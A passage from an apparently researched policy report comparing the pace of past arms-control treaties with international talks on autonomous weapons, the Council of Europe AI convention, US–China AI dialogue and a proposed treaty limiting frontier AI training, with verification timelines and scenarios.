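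Much of the problem remains outside the treaty. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 of these casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. Together these two countries account for half the total, and neither has joined the treaty. These figures don't measure how many more people would have died if the treaty's members had kept their 55 million mines.

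Critics of a treaty without the main powers need to show that waiting would have achieved more. The 1996 rules on mines are a useful comparison because they came from the slower consensus process and the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted them. The rules restrict how states use mines but let states keep them, and they did not stop Russia from mining large parts of Ukraine. The fast landmine treaty clearly achieved more among its members.

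The case for the nuclear prohibition treaty is weaker so far. Many of the states that joined the landmine ban gave up mines they had, so the ban could reduce harm even if no outsider changed its behaviour. The nuclear treaty's parties had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so it can reduce existing arsenals only if it influences governments that refused to negotiate it. Those governments also value nuclear weapons far more than most armies valued mines in 1997. The treaty's supporters can reasonably answer that norms take decades and that the nuclear powers were not offering a faster route. But the withdrawals from the landmine ban suggest that governments may abandon even a well-established norm when they decide they need the weapon.

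## How far have international talks on AI got, and how fast?

On 21 November 2026, the members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who had earlier failed to agree on bans on landmines and cluster munitions, agreed to spend two more years on autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons since 2014 without deciding whether to write a treaty. A different group of governments, most of them European, finished a binding convention on civilian uses of AI in under two and a half years. The United Nations has set up two bodies on AI, and the United States and China have promised each other a channel for warnings, but no one has a mandate to negotiate binding rules in either setting.

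### Autonomous weapons since 2014

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus. The convention's rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of new rules want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human approval. The operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. Many armed drones don't fit this description because a person still chooses each target.

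Experts met informally to discuss lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Several governments, including Cuba and Pakistan, asked for a ban at the first meeting. In December 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but no state is required to give up a weapon.

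At the next review conference, in December 2021, many governments asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States, Russia and India were among those that refused. In May 2023 Argentina, the Philippines and several other states submitted a full draft protocol, but the group did not adopt it as the basis for its work.

That November the parties gave the group a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on the convention's annual meeting. An instrument can be a treaty, but it can also be a political declaration or a code of conduct. The parties asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and allowed it ten days of meetings a year.

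The group therefore had 30 meeting days over three years, about six working weeks, whereas the twelve governments that revised the IAEA Statute in 1956 spent seven weeks on it in one spring. The group's chairman, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a rolling text in 2024, as the chemical weapons negotiators had done in the 1980s, and held informal consultations between sessions.

The convention itself was barely functioning by then. In September 2025 its three regional groups could not name a candidate to chair the annual meeting. Uganda's ambassador eventually agreed to chair it, on the understanding that it would last no more than a day and include no general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

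Support for negotiations nevertheless grew. The women's peace organisation WILPF reports that the number of states wanting to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during the group's week-long meeting in March 2026, as a group of African states and others joined. By August, 66 of these were parties to the convention, according to a briefing by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

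### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirms that humanitarian law applies. It calls for enough human judgement and control to comply with that law, and for measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life. It also covers responsibility and accountability.

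This went further than the 2019 principles and completed much of the preparatory work. All the parties, including Russia, the United States and China, accepted a common description of the weapon. Defining the weapon had been one of the main obstacles in the talks on space weapons. But Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. It also said that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining issues.

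Russia's statement shows how little the agreed wording might restrict. Its delegate called human control important but said each state should choose its form. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian advantages. A more accurate weapon could kill fewer civilians, and humanitarian law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish them from soldiers. But the law does not specify how much a commander must know about where and when a weapon will strike before activating it. If each government can decide that for itself, they can all accept "human control" and still deploy very different weapons.

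### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross had made the same request beforehand in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*.

Farge (2026) writes in the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Delegates spent much of the last night on a few words and finished after four on Saturday morning.

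The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The expert group will do the work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

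Officials judged this more kindly than campaigners did. Thöni called it a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement, though she said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. She pointed out that a binding agreement was still possible. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a treaty to be concluded by 2026, but states have just missed that deadline and have not yet agreed to begin negotiating one.

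The Red Cross said it regretted that the conference had not agreed to an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Anews. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who also chairs the working group on biological weapons, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. An unnamed diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

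The expert group's mandate ended with the conference, so the parties could have let the group lapse. They now have an agreed set of elements, a deadline and, for the first time, an instruction to produce a whole instrument. But any of the 128 parties can still prevent the group from recommending a treaty.

### Is this a negotiation yet?

| Period | What the parties asked for | Discussion or negotiation |
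|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | Informal exchanges among experts | Discussion |
| 2017 to 2023 | Study of the subject; guiding principles in 2019 | Discussion |
| 2024 to 2026 | Elements of an instrument | Drafting, with no agreement to make a treaty |
| 2027 to 2028 | An instrument, with a recommendation on its legal form | Drafting, with a treaty possible |

The new mandate is still not a negotiating mandate, because states may end up with a text that binds nobody.

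Talks can still produce a treaty when their mandate leaves the legal form open. In December 2002 the parties to the same convention told a group to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded bombs and shells left behind after wars, also without saying it would be binding. Less than a year later, in November 2003, they adopted a binding protocol by consensus. They had also banned blinding lasers in 1995. So neither the convention's rules nor the vague word "instrument" can fully explain twelve years without a treaty on autonomous weapons.

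The military value of the weapons explains more of the difference in pace. Few armies had plans that depended on blinding lasers, and clearing old shells costs money but doesn't require giving up any military advantage. Armed forces in Ukraine and elsewhere now want weapons that can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to their operator, and the states that make the most advanced ones would lose the most from a ban.

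Verification would also be difficult. The same drone might attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software, so an inspector could learn little from examining the aircraft about how its owner would use it. Inspecting the software could reveal how to defeat the weapon. The parties have hardly begun to address this problem, and a protocol might leave out verification, as the landmine ban largely did.

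Of the earlier negotiations, the talks on weapons in space are the most like those on autonomous weapons. Both concern valuable weapons that resemble civilian machines, and neither has a negotiating mandate. The autonomous weapons talks are further along because all the parties have accepted some common text. Like those talks, the biological weapons working group may recommend binding measures but cannot adopt any.

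Talks on autonomous weapons may also move outside the convention, as the landmine talks did. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument on these weapons. If all the convention's parties voted, 86 votes would make a two-thirds majority. The roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules would probably be enough, though some may not be parties. Supporters could take the subject to the Assembly or to a separate conference, but they would probably lose the states that build most of these weapons.

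### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, works mainly on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In September 2019 its governments asked a preparatory committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The committee delivered a list of possible elements in December 2021. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in January 2022 to draft a legal instrument, which became a binding framework convention.

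The European Union and eleven states from outside the Council of Europe also took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Russia did not, because the Council had expelled it in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. China did not take part either. The committee agreed on a text in March 2024, and the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May.

The preparatory committee spent its two years in discussion. When the drafting committee negotiated the text, it had a clear task. States had accepted that there would be a legal instrument before they argued over its wording. In the talks on autonomous weapons, states have postponed deciding whether to have an instrument until the wording exists.

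The hardest dispute in Strasbourg was over whether the convention should apply to private companies. The European Union wanted it to, while the United States and some other governments wanted it to cover only public authorities. The final text applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each state must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

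Two other exemptions removed the subjects on which the same governments were least likely to agree. The convention does not cover national defence at all. States also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

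The remaining duties are general. States must have measures to protect people's rights when they use AI, to assess risks, and to give people a way to complain. Each government decides how to do this in its own law. There are no international inspectors, and the parties report to a conference of their own representatives. The European Union was finishing a much more detailed AI law at the same time, so signing required little that it did not already intend to do.

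The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It gained ten signatories that day, including the European Union, Britain, Israel and the United States, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in early 2025. It can enter into force no sooner than three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. None had done so by mid-2025, so the treaty could not enter into force until more than a year after it opened for signature. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it under a president who opposes international rules on AI.

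The AI convention came about in a similar way to the Vienna Convention on ozone, which also left specific limits for later. But the ozone conference immediately asked for a protocol, while nobody has commissioned one for the AI convention. Like the partial test ban, which omitted underground tests, the AI convention exempts the part of the problem with the most military importance. In both cases, the negotiators finished quickly once they had left that part out.

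### A panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it, member states promised an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Eleven months later, on 26 August 2025, the Assembly set out the terms of both in a resolution that passed without a vote.

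The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year it is to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without telling governments which policies to adopt. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The resolution scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military uses of AI.

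Both bodies are for study and discussion. The resolution does not give either a mandate to draft a treaty, so the three measures of duration do not apply. The eleven months show how quickly states can create a body that has no power over them.

Like the seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts, the AI panel has no authority to negotiate. But the seismologists were preparing for a test ban that governments had already proposed, while the AI panel summarises existing research and the Assembly has no corresponding treaty on its agenda. The panel's reports could still help future negotiators by settling some factual disputes in advance. The seismologists waited 17 years for a negotiating mandate, so the panel's usefulness would not mean that negotiations are close.

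### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have moved faster with each other, but they have agreed only to talk. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited the White House, the American government announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November.

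The US and Chinese governments each published their own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The American text uses "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Otherwise they describe the same two arrangements in nearly the same words. Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for one side to notify the other.

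On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

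Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). It is hard to tell from these accounts whether the leaders agreed on a rule or expressed similar hopes.

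Even Bessent's version would restrict little. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new statement covers more kinds of weapons, but a commander who orders a "major" operation and then leaves thousands of drones to choose their own targets would apparently comply with it. The talks in Geneva are about those individual attacks, and the United States was opposing binding rules there in the same week. On the day he met Xi, Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

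The incident channel most resembles the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States proposed better communications in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963. They agreed quickly because the hotline helped both sides avoid an accidental war and didn't require either to give up weapons. The partial test ban followed within weeks, but it had its own causes and a draft that was already ten months old, whereas the United States and China have no draft treaty on AI.

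### How long the talks have lasted

The table applies the three measures up to 21 November 2026. The starting dates are again debatable. Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, and counting from then would add a year to the first row. The second row starts with the decision to study a legal framework, much as the earlier table dated the biological weapons protocol from the creation of its first expert group.

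| Process | Time from first proposal | Negotiating time | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | over 12 y 6 m, from May 2014 | over 3 y 6 m from the 2023 draft protocol; no mandate to negotiate a treaty | none |
| Council of Europe convention | 4 y 8 m, from September 2019 | 2 y 4 m, from January 2022 | over 1 y |
| UN panel and dialogue | no treaty proposed | none | none |
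| American and Chinese dialogue | no treaty proposed | none | none |

The talks on autonomous weapons have already lasted longer than any of the nine concluded treaties took from first proposal to adoption, except the chemical convention and the comprehensive test ban. If the expert group keeps to its deadline and the parties adopt a protocol at the end of 2028, the talks will have taken about fourteen and a half years. The protocol would then need 20 ratifications and another six months before it bound any state.

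The negotiating time in the first row is a generous count, because it includes a draft that only some states supported. The earlier table did the same for weapons in space. If the count required a mandate to negotiate a treaty, neither negotiation would count as having begun.

The Council of Europe's AI convention took two years and four months to negotiate, about as long as the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither treaty provides for inspectors. The Council of Europe's convention is the only AI treaty in the table that states have finished, so an estimate of the pace of AI diplomacy based only on concluded treaties would rest on this one text, which does not cover national defence.

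## Could an agreement on advanced AI be reached faster than the earlier treaties?

Governments have no mandate to negotiate limits on the most powerful AI systems, but researchers have already drafted a treaty that would set such limits. It would start with only the United States and China, so it would avoid the need for consensus among 128 states, which has slowed the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. But it would require those two governments to give up far more than they are being asked to give up in Geneva.

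### What the draft treaty would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the full text of a proposed agreement, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely.

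The draft treaty's main limit is on training, the computation that produces a model. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Companies had already passed the higher threshold by 2025, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, but the treaty would restrict research into better ways of training new ones.

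The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. If a state tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft agreement does not exist. They call their numbers best guesses and expect governments to split the draft's contents among several agreements, as they did for nuclear weapons. The drawbacks they list include the loss of the American lead in AI and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. The draft has no end date, so if Fearon's bargaining theory is right, governments would bargain longer over its terms.

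### Few parties, and chips that inspectors could count

Most of the companies that can train the strongest models are American or Chinese. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The two governments could therefore achieve a lot before any others joined.

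Negotiations between only two parties are not always quick. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the Outer Space Treaty between themselves and finished it in six months. But they needed nine years of intermittent talks for START, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's. New START, which kept much of that inspection system, took about a year in 2009 and 2010.

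America's lead over China in AI is also shorter than most treaty negotiations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts it at about seven months. Of the nine main treaties, only the Outer Space Treaty took less time to negotiate. China could reach the level America was at when talks began well before the two countries agreed on a text, and each government might hope to get better terms by waiting.

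Governments have limited a prized weapon quickly before. The five main naval powers met in Washington in November 1921 and signed a treaty limiting their battleships in February 1922. Rivals could count battleships without inspectors because the ships were so large and expensive, and the same is true of the largest data centres. But the naval treaty gave each country a share that roughly matched its strength, while the AI draft sets one training limit for everyone, which removes the leader's advantage. Finke records that several members broke the naval limits, in spirit or outright, before Japan gave notice to end the treaty.

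Training a leading AI model is easier to detect than a biological weapons laboratory, because it takes thousands of specialised chips that few manufacturers can make. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat.

Nuclear inspectors had a similar advantage, but Baker finds that the early system for checking the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. An incomplete count of AI chips could also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Running together at full speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the limit above which training would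 be banned in under three hours.

A ready draft saves time only once the main governments accept it as a basis for negotiation. The partial test ban went quickly in 1963 partly because a text was already available, but the Soviet draft on chemical weapons came twenty years before the treaty. Researchers wrote the draft agreement on AI, so governments would still have to accept it as a basis.

The United States and China could also agree first and invite others later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their identical drafts of the non-proliferation treaty. Other states won changes to those drafts within months, and several important ones stayed out of the treaty. Under the AI draft, outsiders would have a stronger reason to join, because only members could own AI chips in large numbers. The Montreal Protocol attracted members in a similar way, by cutting outsiders off from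 trade in CFCs.

### Would a serious accident change what leaders want?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could lead rivals to cooperate. It cites the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that cooperation after such a threat can be deep and relatively quick.

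The UN Security Council can impose obligations faster than a treaty can. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, it ordered all member states to make financing terrorism a crime. Such orders bind every member without ratification. But the United States and China can each veto them, so the Council could act on AI only after the two had agreed. Governments also find it easier to act against a common enemy, as they did in 2001, than to limit their own armed forces or leading companies.

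Earlier shocks did not reliably speed up treaties, and an AI accident could make leaders more determined to stay ahead. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). A government that agreed might respond to an accident by tightening security and continuing development.

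American voters would probably accept some limits. In an October poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer on the forum LessWrong. But their president opposes global regulation. In November he reportedly reached a modest understanding with Xi on human involvement in military decisions, but even that did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

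### Is AI too different from the earlier technologies?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons why nuclear arms control may be a poor model for AI. Governments developed nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that need a lot of infrastructure. And AI may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. The paper concludes that it may be too early for AI arms control and recommends confidence-building measures instead, in which governments reduce risk by being open with each other without accepting limits.

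A treaty on training leading AI models would resemble the nuclear treaties more closely than one on who may possess a model, because training still needs chips and electricity on an industrial scale. Anyone who obtains a finished model's files can copy them, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, reports the worry that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

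Private ownership of AI could help or hinder an agreement. AI companies look more like the drug companies that lobbied against the biological protocol than the chemical companies that accepted inspectors, because their models and code are their most valuable property. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and concludes that governments will probably accept openness in proportion to the danger they see. If so, they might reject an inspection system this year and accept the same system after an accident.

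The largest obstacle is probably the value of what the parties would give up. DuPont could support limits on CFCs because it expected to sell substitutes. A company barred from training larger models would have no obvious substitute, although it could keep selling the models it has. Military planners would also have to accept that their country could not build a system better than the other side's best. The chemical weapons convention came when the two main owners of those weapons no longer expected to rely on them, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

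### How long would verification take to build?

The most detailed estimates come from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed one very soon, but only with strong political will and access to each other's data centres. On-site inspectors can replace some of the technology that is still unfinished.

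| Method | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips in known data centres | Could start at once | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Registering groups of over 10,000 H100s or their equivalent | First day of the treaty | Scher and colleagues |
| Registering groups of over 100 | 100 days | Scher and colleagues |
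| Registering all groups of over 16 | Two years | Scher and colleagues |
| Secure processors that watch existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to fit it | Scher and Thiergart |
| AI systems that refuse to help break an agreement | A few years for present systems, perhaps much longer for stronger ones | Scher and Thiergart |

The methods available soonest mainly show where the chips are and what employees are willing to reveal. It is much harder to tell whether a chip is running an existing model, which the draft allows, or training a new one. The secure processors would help, but in July 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies involved. They expect a determined state to get around devices on or near the chips until there is substantial progress.

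The registration times also exclude earlier preparation. Under the plan, inspectors could register the largest data centres on the first day only because governments are assumed to have tracked them beforehand. A short final stage would follow much longer preparation, as it did with the 33-day conference on the IAEA Statute.

Baker is cautiously optimistic. He argues that enough preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level governments managed in nuclear arms control. This preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, and setting up an incomplete early system that governments could expand quickly. He notes that states currently seem less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons.

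### Nine doublings in one negotiation

The usual argument that treaties are too slow for AI rests on a comparison of two rates. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI systems can do doubles every four months, and a negotiation takes three years. Then:

growth during the talks = 2^(months of talks ÷ months per doubling) = 2^(36 ÷ 4) = 2⁹ = 512

This is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR, a research group, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time for that length of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but 89 days since 2024.

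| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | about 35 times |
| 4 months | 9 | 512 times |
| 89 days | 12.3 | about 5,000 times |

The measurements are uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20 per cent, and in May it called results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 512-fold increase from 16 hours would mean tasks of about 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work. Nobody has measured anything close to that, and the trend could slow long before then. The danger a system poses also does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

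A second trend, the improvement of training methods, affects the treaty's limits more directly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years of talks, developers could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what took 27 times as much at the start. A group of 16 H100s, the largest that could escape monitoring, would need about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Three years later, the same group could train an equally capable model in 27 days. The draft restricts research for this reason, and those restrictions are probably its most controversial part.

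Delay could also change what a treaty has to control. If companies train a dangerous model before the limits apply, governments would have to supervise how people use it as well as how developers train its successors. That would require far more intrusive inspections, which earlier negotiators took a long time to agree on.

### Rules that change without a new treaty

Negotiators arguably need not predict the technology if they can adjust the rules later. Under the AI draft, a technical body could change thresholds and definitions, though either the United States or China could veto the changes. The two governments could also amend the main text for all members by agreeing between themselves. That would be faster than any procedure in the earlier treaties, but other states might refuse to join on those terms, and parliaments might object to duties they never approved.

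The Montreal Protocol shows that adjusting limits can work, but its rules let two thirds of the parties impose a new limit on the rest. Under the AI draft, a single veto would keep the old limit in place. Vetoes have been a problem for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia blocked updates to the group's control lists.

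An AI treaty that kept its old limit would get weaker every year. Negotiators could reduce this risk by writing a falling limit into the text, for example one that falls to a third of its previous level each year unless both governments agree to stop it. A veto would then no longer help the side that wanted looser rules. But the parties would have to accept the schedule at the start, which could make the first negotiation harder.

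### A smaller agreement first

Governments could also begin with an easier agreement. Baker points out that all the strongest systems of nuclear verification followed weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers allowed inspections of their medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

Scher and colleagues describe a similar path in six stages. The United States and China would first make joint declarations and start research on verification. They would then exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before very large training runs. Negotiations on binding limits would come only in the third stage. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 would fit into the first two stages.

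Some limited agreements, such as the Vienna Convention on ozone, led to stronger ones, while others, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, did not. The ozone conference had immediately ordered work on the next agreement. A first agreement on AI would therefore be more useful if it required a second and set a date for it.

### Company promises and national laws

Companies and parliaments could slow AI development while governments negotiate. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not exceed them until they can monitor their models better. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply (Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Eight days later, the company's leaders called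 on other developers to join (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone as a reason for shared rules.

Amodei wants a national law, and his outline includes safety tests that could stop a release and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, want to ban superintelligence.

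Such measures could give negotiators more time. If they lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight, task length would grow about 23 times during a three-year negotiation instead of 512 times. But the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 also rested on public statements, and it collapsed before the three powers had a treaty. A national law is harder to abandon than a company's promise, but companies would object that it does not bind their foreign rivals.

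### The danger of fixing bad rules

Negotiating quickly could do harm if the rules turn out to be wrong. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that their definition of AI may be too broad. A limit on training that is too low would block useful medicines or software without improving safety, and one that is too high would make people feel safer than they are. Once a treaty is in force, some members will benefit from its mistakes and resist correcting them.

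Finke suggests acting early by setting limits that would apply for five years rather than permanently. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This reverses the order of the ozone agreements, in which governments did research first and set limits later. Finke surveyed earlier treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had succeeded.

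A fixed term should also shorten the negotiation. But, as Finke acknowledges, companies could spend its last years preparing to race as soon as the limits expired.

The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of chips. Finke recommends four months' notice without that requirement, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months and members might need to respond to an outsider who was catching up. Governments would probably sign Finke's version sooner, but it would let a member resume training soon after leaving.

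### One scenario, stage by stage

Suppose a serious accident persuades the American and Chinese governments that they both want a verified limit on training. They are the only parties at first. The treaty lasts five years, covers only training, and relies on declarations, inspectors and intelligence services instead of new devices. The time to reach agreement is measured from the day of the accident until inspectors have registered every group of more than 100 H100s, or equivalent chips, in both countries.

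| Stage | Quick | Middle | Slow | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident to the order to negotiate | 3 months | 9 months | 24 months | Middle: the Cuban crisis preceded Kennedy's announcement of talks by 7 months, and China's first test preceded the American draft on non-proliferation by 10. Quick and slow: guesses |
| Order to signature | 6 months | 36 months | 108 months | Outer Space Treaty; median of the treaties with inspectors; START |
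| Signature to entry into force | 2 months | 15 months | 40 months | Partial test ban; median of eight treaties; START |
| Registration of chips | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | The 100 days in the draft, then about twice and four times as long |
| **Total** | **14 months** | **5 years 6 months** | **15 years 4 months** | |

These totals are not a forecast, because they leave out the chance that no such accident happens, that one happens but makes the two governments compete harder, or that the talks never finish. The quick column is also slightly optimistic, because it combines the shortest negotiation with the shortest ratification. Together these take eight months, while the partial test ban, the fastest of the nine treaties from draft to entry into force, took over thirteen.

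The slow total is 170 months longer than the quick one, and negotiation accounts for 102 of those months, so the total depends mostly on how soon the two governments can agree on terms. Ratification matters less, and the governments could avoid some of that wait if both applied the limits provisionally from the day they signed. This would reduce the middle total from 66 months to 51.

The scenario also assumes that both sides would accept inspectors without new monitoring devices. They might instead insist on secure processors, which need up to two years of design and testing. If that work began with the order to negotiate, the quick total could rise from 14 months to about 30, plus the time to install the devices. The middle total would hardly change, because engineers could finish the work while diplomats were still negotiating. Slow progress on verification would therefore cause the longest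 delay if the two governments were ready to agree quickly.
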